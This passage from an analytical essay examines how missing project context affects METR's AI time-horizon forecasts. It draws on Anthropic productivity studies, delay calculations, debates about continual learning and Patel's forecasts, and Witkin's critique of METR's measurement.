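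Maintainers merged 79% of the accepted pull requests without any visible feedback or correction. However, whoever started the agent may have supplied context that doesn't appear on GitHub, for example by writing a page of instructions or sending back three earlier versions.

### Staff impressions at AI companies

Employees of AI companies use strong models on their own large codebases every day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside the companies. Much of the evidence the companies have published so far is employees' impressions and counts of output.

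According to The Decoder, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, and that the true figure is a bit below four.

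METR (2026) calculated how much more researchers would get done overall if they produced eight times as much code. In the simplest version of its formula, the overall gain is 8 raised to the power of the share of time that coding used to take. If coding took a third of the time, the gain is the cube root of 8, so the researcher gets twice as much done. The other two-thirds includes much of what an insider contributes, such as deciding what to build and judging the quality of the result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower figure, guessing with low confidence that AI speeds up the staff's work by about 1.55 times.

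Developers' estimates in the 2025 trial were wrong by 39 percentage points, which is a good reason to be wary of such impressions. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, and thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a threefold increase in speed but a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap like this because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard for their data. In one question, METR asked how many people with "same skills, same knowledge" but no AI a team would need to replace the respondent. This wording holds project knowledge constant, so respondents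 shouldn't credit AI with the months a real replacement would spend settling in.

The respondents may still have been too optimistic. METR examined the seven who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both claims were too high. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

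### Agents and attention at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR conducted an 11-week study inside Anthropic that included interviews with about 15 employees, as Lorica summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

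The doubling describes a whole company's progress, so it includes everything Anthropic's staff know about their own projects. It also concerns how fast new models improve on well-defined tasks, not how well agents handle Anthropic's code.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. This account suggests that the researcher still decides what is worth trying, which takes knowledge of the project, while the AI does the part that a well-briefed stranger could do. Staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

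At Anthropic, employees' time has become the scarce resource. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to track their agents instead. Hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise.

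Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI, and its agents take part in Slack chats. An agent that can read those chats may learn of decisions nobody has put in a document, but employees who can't read all of its work won't always notice when it guesses wrong.

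## Arguments and forecasts about correcting for missing context

Many people use time horizons to forecast when an agent will be able to do a month of a person's work. If that person already knows the project, and METR's times come from people who don't, the forecast date is too early. The size of the error depends largely on whether the gap in speed between insiders and outsiders is the same for short and long jobs.

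### Turning a ratio into a delay

Kwa and colleagues argue that an error of the same size at every length matters little. If true horizons are always *k* times shorter than the published ones, agents reach any given length late by a fixed amount:

delay = doubling time × log₂ *k*

Their example starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A month of work, which they count as 167 hours, is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If every horizon is really half as long, agents need one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. But if the doubling time is really twice as long, all eight doublings are slower, which adds 4.8 years.

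The gap of five to 18 times on METR's internal issues equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, one doubling every 3.6 months, correcting for the gap would mean a delay of about eight to 15 months. At the slower rate in the 2025 paper, one doubling every seven months, the delay would have been 16 to 29 months.

Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours, or a month of work, around September 2027, and a month of an insider's work between May and December 2028. METR hasn't published these dates, and they apply only to work that needs as much context as its internal issues. On METR's benchmark tasks, an insider might be only about 1.3 times as fast as an outsider, which would mean a delay of six weeks.

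If the ratio changes with the length of the job, the delay changes too. The table shows this for a job that takes an insider 167 hours.

| How long an outsider takes | Outsider's time on the 167-hour job | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 times as long | 835 hours | 8.4 months |
| Always 18 times as long | 3,006 hours | 15 months |
| 64 to 93 minutes longer | about 168 hours | 1 to 1.5 days |
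| 70 minutes longer, plus 2.1 times as long | 352 hours | 3.9 months |
| 5 times as long on a one-hour job, with the ratio rising by a fifth at each doubling | about 3,200 hours | 15.3 months |

In the last row, each doubling in insiders' hours takes about 4.5 months instead of 3.6, so the delay grows with the length of the job. A forecast for year-long jobs would be delayed more than one for month-long jobs.

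The few timings available, including those on SWE-bench Verified, suggest that the ratio shrinks as jobs get longer. That would make a 15-month delay too long for a month-long job. But the timed jobs took a few hours at most, so they are poor evidence about month-long ones. Timing insiders and outsiders on a few jobs that take an insider a week would be a much better test. If the ratio on those jobs differed greatly from the ratio on short ones, the constant-factor argument would fail.

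The argument also assumes that missing context makes jobs longer but never impossible. Suppose 30% of jobs at every length depend on a fact that nobody tells the agent, and it always fails those. To succeed half the time overall, it would need a 71% success rate on the rest. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, its horizon would be 2.9 times shorter, a delay of five and a half months. But however capable it became, it could never reach an 80% success rate at any length unless somebody gave it the missing facts.

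### Context overhang

The AI researcher Samuel Albanie expected companies to do that. In a comment on METR's 2025 paper, he predicted that time horizons would soon rise well above the trend, sharply at first and then more smoothly.

Albanie reasoned that long, valuable jobs usually need a lot of context, and that people work much faster once they have it (roughly ten times faster, judging by METR's internal issues). Agents can read far faster than people, but companies weren't showing them what new staff see, such as chat threads, emails, plans and conversation notes. Albanie called this unused information a "context overhang". Much of it was in formats meant for people, and sharing it raised security problems, but Albanie expected companies to overcome both because the information was so valuable. Albanie expected agents to then get most of the benefit that people get from learning the context,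 and perhaps more, since no employee can read 100,000 chat threads.

If Albanie is right, the delay in the table could mostly disappear. An agent that absorbs a project's history in minutes doesn't need the time an outsider spends learning the project, so the time an insider takes on a task might become the better guide to what the agent can do.

A prediction market on the next doubling time, which came out of the same discussion, resolved "yes" after METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 and found a horizon of about 110 minutes, significantly above the long-run trend. But METR used its usual self-contained tasks, with no company emails or plans to read, so extra context can't have caused the jump, and the result didn't test Albanie's explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth since 2024 came instead from developers starting to train models to carry out long sequences of actions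 by rewarding successful outcomes.

That explanation depends on agents making good use of the information once they have it. The evidence so far is mixed. In *SWE Context Bench*, notes on earlier work helped the agent when researchers picked out the relevant one, but not when the agent had to search them all itself. Newer models may search better. A company could test the explanation properly by giving an agent everything a new employee can read. If the agent then improved no more on jobs that need context than on self-contained jobs, Albanie would be wrong about the overhang.

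### A month-long horizon and a new employee's first month

Kwa and colleagues suggest that missing context may stop being a problem once agents reach a one-month horizon. New employees begin to complete their onboarding and become productive after about a month, so an agent with that horizon "could be capable of acquiring context like a human employee" and could then do high-context tasks as well as low-context ones. They acknowledge that onboarding can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year.

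Even if they are right, the agent would need time to learn. A newcomer who spent a month learning a project and then worked at an insider's pace would need two months for a month-long job. That is one extra doubling, which takes 3.6 months at the latest rate.

The argument's weak point is the inference that an agent able to do a month of self-contained work could also spend a month learning from colleagues. An agent could write a large program from a complete specification without having to find out what anyone wanted. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, has since been more cautious about such long horizons. In a January 2026 METR note, Kwa points out that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, while none of METR's tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person. If an agent had a three-year horizon, nobody could say whether it would match an employee who gets regular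 feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

A direct test would give an agent with a one-month horizon a series of jobs on the same project. If it did no better on the later jobs than a fresh copy of itself, the comparison with a new employee would be wrong.

### Whether models can learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, doubts that today's models can learn a job the way people do. Patel (2025) argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements with practice. A model can do some of this within a session, but loses what it learned when the session ends.

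Patel compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. When one student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, who has also never played. Patel also reports that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because it had compressed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the optimisation. Naur described how a team that inherits a program without its designers can make the same mistake.

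Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example of how local such knowledge can be. A biologist had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that people can pick up such small tasks but nobody will build a separate training process for each one in every laboratory. In June 2025, Patel put even odds on AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032, and in December thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

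Some of those who disagree think agents mainly need better records. The newsletter Interconnects called the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and expected better management of users' information in 2026. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less pessimistic and thinks much of the problem can be solved by putting effort into the tools. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long context and saved memories can replace changes to the model itself for most practical purposes. The research group Epoch AI reports that the amount of text models can take in at once has been growing 30-fold a year, although using all of it can be slow and expensive.

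Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that models can learn by trial and error much as people do, but need more examples and are worse at judging their own work. Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and models are improving on both. Greenblatt also thought that problems other than these usually held models back. In mid-2025, models couldn't match a person given three hours on a software task, typically because they were poor agents or got confused. That fits some of the failures in maintainers' reviews, where the agent had the information it needed but still made an obvious error.

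In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel answered the argument about better records. If employees take six months to become productive, Patel thinks the memory requirements rule out keeping all six months in a model's context. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context. At 40,000 tokens a day, six months would come to about 7.3 million tokens and 2.3 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs compress this a good deal, but Patel also thinks remembering everything is the wrong goal, because people get better at a job by keeping a few insights and forgetting the rest.

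The alternative is to change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Patel favours training a fresh copy of the model to make the same predictions as a copy that has just been through a long session. This is meant to keep the lessons of the session without memorising the transcript. Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and add what it had learned to its weights.

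According to AI Central's *The Memory Problem*, Nvidia published a method in January 2026 that compresses what a model has read into its weights, so that its speed no longer depends on how much it has read. Another method, InfiniteICL, kept over 62% of the model's accuracy with the full text in view, even after extreme compression. For project work, it would matter what information was lost. Compression can easily lose a rule that comes up once a year, and that may be the rule a newcomer doesn't know. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* takes such research as a sign that continual learning may be closer than most people assume.

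Models also start to lose general abilities when developers keep making small updates for one company or task. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said on Patel's podcast in September 2026 that this happens after a few hundred updates, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary by 张. O'Neill said the kind of method Patel favours has the same problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

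People at the leading companies disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it looks, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. O'Neill's account suggests that no such solution existed by September.

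The dispute is about whether notes and long context can replace practice. Patel would be wrong if an agent with good records of six months on a project were as useful as a colleague who had worked on it for that long, even if the agent's weights had never changed. If agents kept falling behind such colleagues as their records got longer and their search tools improved, the argument for better records would look weak.

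### Patel's change of forecast

Patel has since moved the forecast earlier but has not withdrawn the argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that it was probably most of a decade away. Patel changed the forecast because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics and evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. Patel now thinks AI systems could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and would then quickly produce systems with the abilities current models lack.

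In June 2025, a commenter who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario argued to Patel that an AI without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build one that had it. Patel found this "super implausible" that December. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a case similar to the commenter's. It argues that today's methods might need millions of examples of every job, but that an AI superhuman at AI research could find a method that needs far fewer.

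Patel still thinks that the missing learning abilities make current models less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel says that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". An editor has to learn what Patel and the audience like, which nobody has fully written down.

The new forecast assumes that AI research depends much less on that kind of knowledge. Patel's reason is that researchers can measure much of their progress directly, for example by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are some evidence against this, since the agents did the engineering but judged their own results badly. But those papers addressed open-ended questions, and Patel's argument depends on problems where an agent can measure whether a change worked. The argument would be much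 weaker if agents kept improving on such measures while the models they helped build got no better at learning unfamiliar jobs.

### Critics who reject the measure

All these arguments start from METR's trend. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an article for the publication Transformer, that the trend can't support them. He says the tasks are contrived and the human times come from about three people per task, mostly recruited through METR's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most of them had a reason to go slowly.

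Witkin takes the five- to 18-fold gap as further evidence that the times are too long. Like the red-team post about METR's internal issues, Witkin argues that these times exaggerate a model's ability to replace an engineer with the relevant expertise.

Witkin also rejects the constant-factor defence, arguing that specialists couldn't do very short tasks much faster than METR's baseliners did, but might do long ones far faster. If so, horizons have been growing more slowly than METR reports, which is the possibility in the last row of the table. The evidence from SWE-bench Verified suggests the opposite, but it concerns familiarity with a project. Witkin's point is partly about expertise in a field, which nobody has tested separately.

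METR did not comment to Transformer, but Kwa's January note discusses some of the same points. Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners, and that the time horizons estimated for individual models are imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Kwa also expects benchmarks to overstate models' abilities because developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade.

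Kwa's main defence of the trend is that METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. A range of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, 11 doublings would remain and the doubling time would be only about 21% longer. The defence is weaker for recent progress. The rise from o1's 39 minutes to 27 hours is only 5.4 doublings. If the whole fivefold error built up over that period, about three doublings would remain and the doubling time would be 76% longer. Kwa acknowledges a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks had only estimated times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

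Witkin's other objection is that models may have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 families of HCAST tasks that Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. METR (2026) later reported that about 15% of its enlarged collection is public, and that leaving those tasks out makes little difference to most models' horizons, though it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. That drop is less than one doubling, so memorised answers of this kind would change forecasts less than the gap between insiders and outsiders might.

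A horizon corrected for context still wouldn't be a forecast of automation. Epoch AI points out that real jobs often need success rates of 95% or more. For a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success, a simple extrapolation puts the 99% horizon below one minute, though METR's data are too sparse to measure it. Kwa also notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, a bigger gap than any METR found between maintainers and contractors.

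Witkin concludes that METR's graph "cannot be saved". One reader replied that the graph still contains some information, and suggested that Witkin turn the criticisms into predictions, for example about how long a different group of baseliners would take. METR could test this by paying specialists a fixed fee to repeat a sample of short and long tasks. If the specialists were faster by the same factor on both, the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin would be right that the error affects the doubling time if they sped up by a much larger factor on the long tasks.
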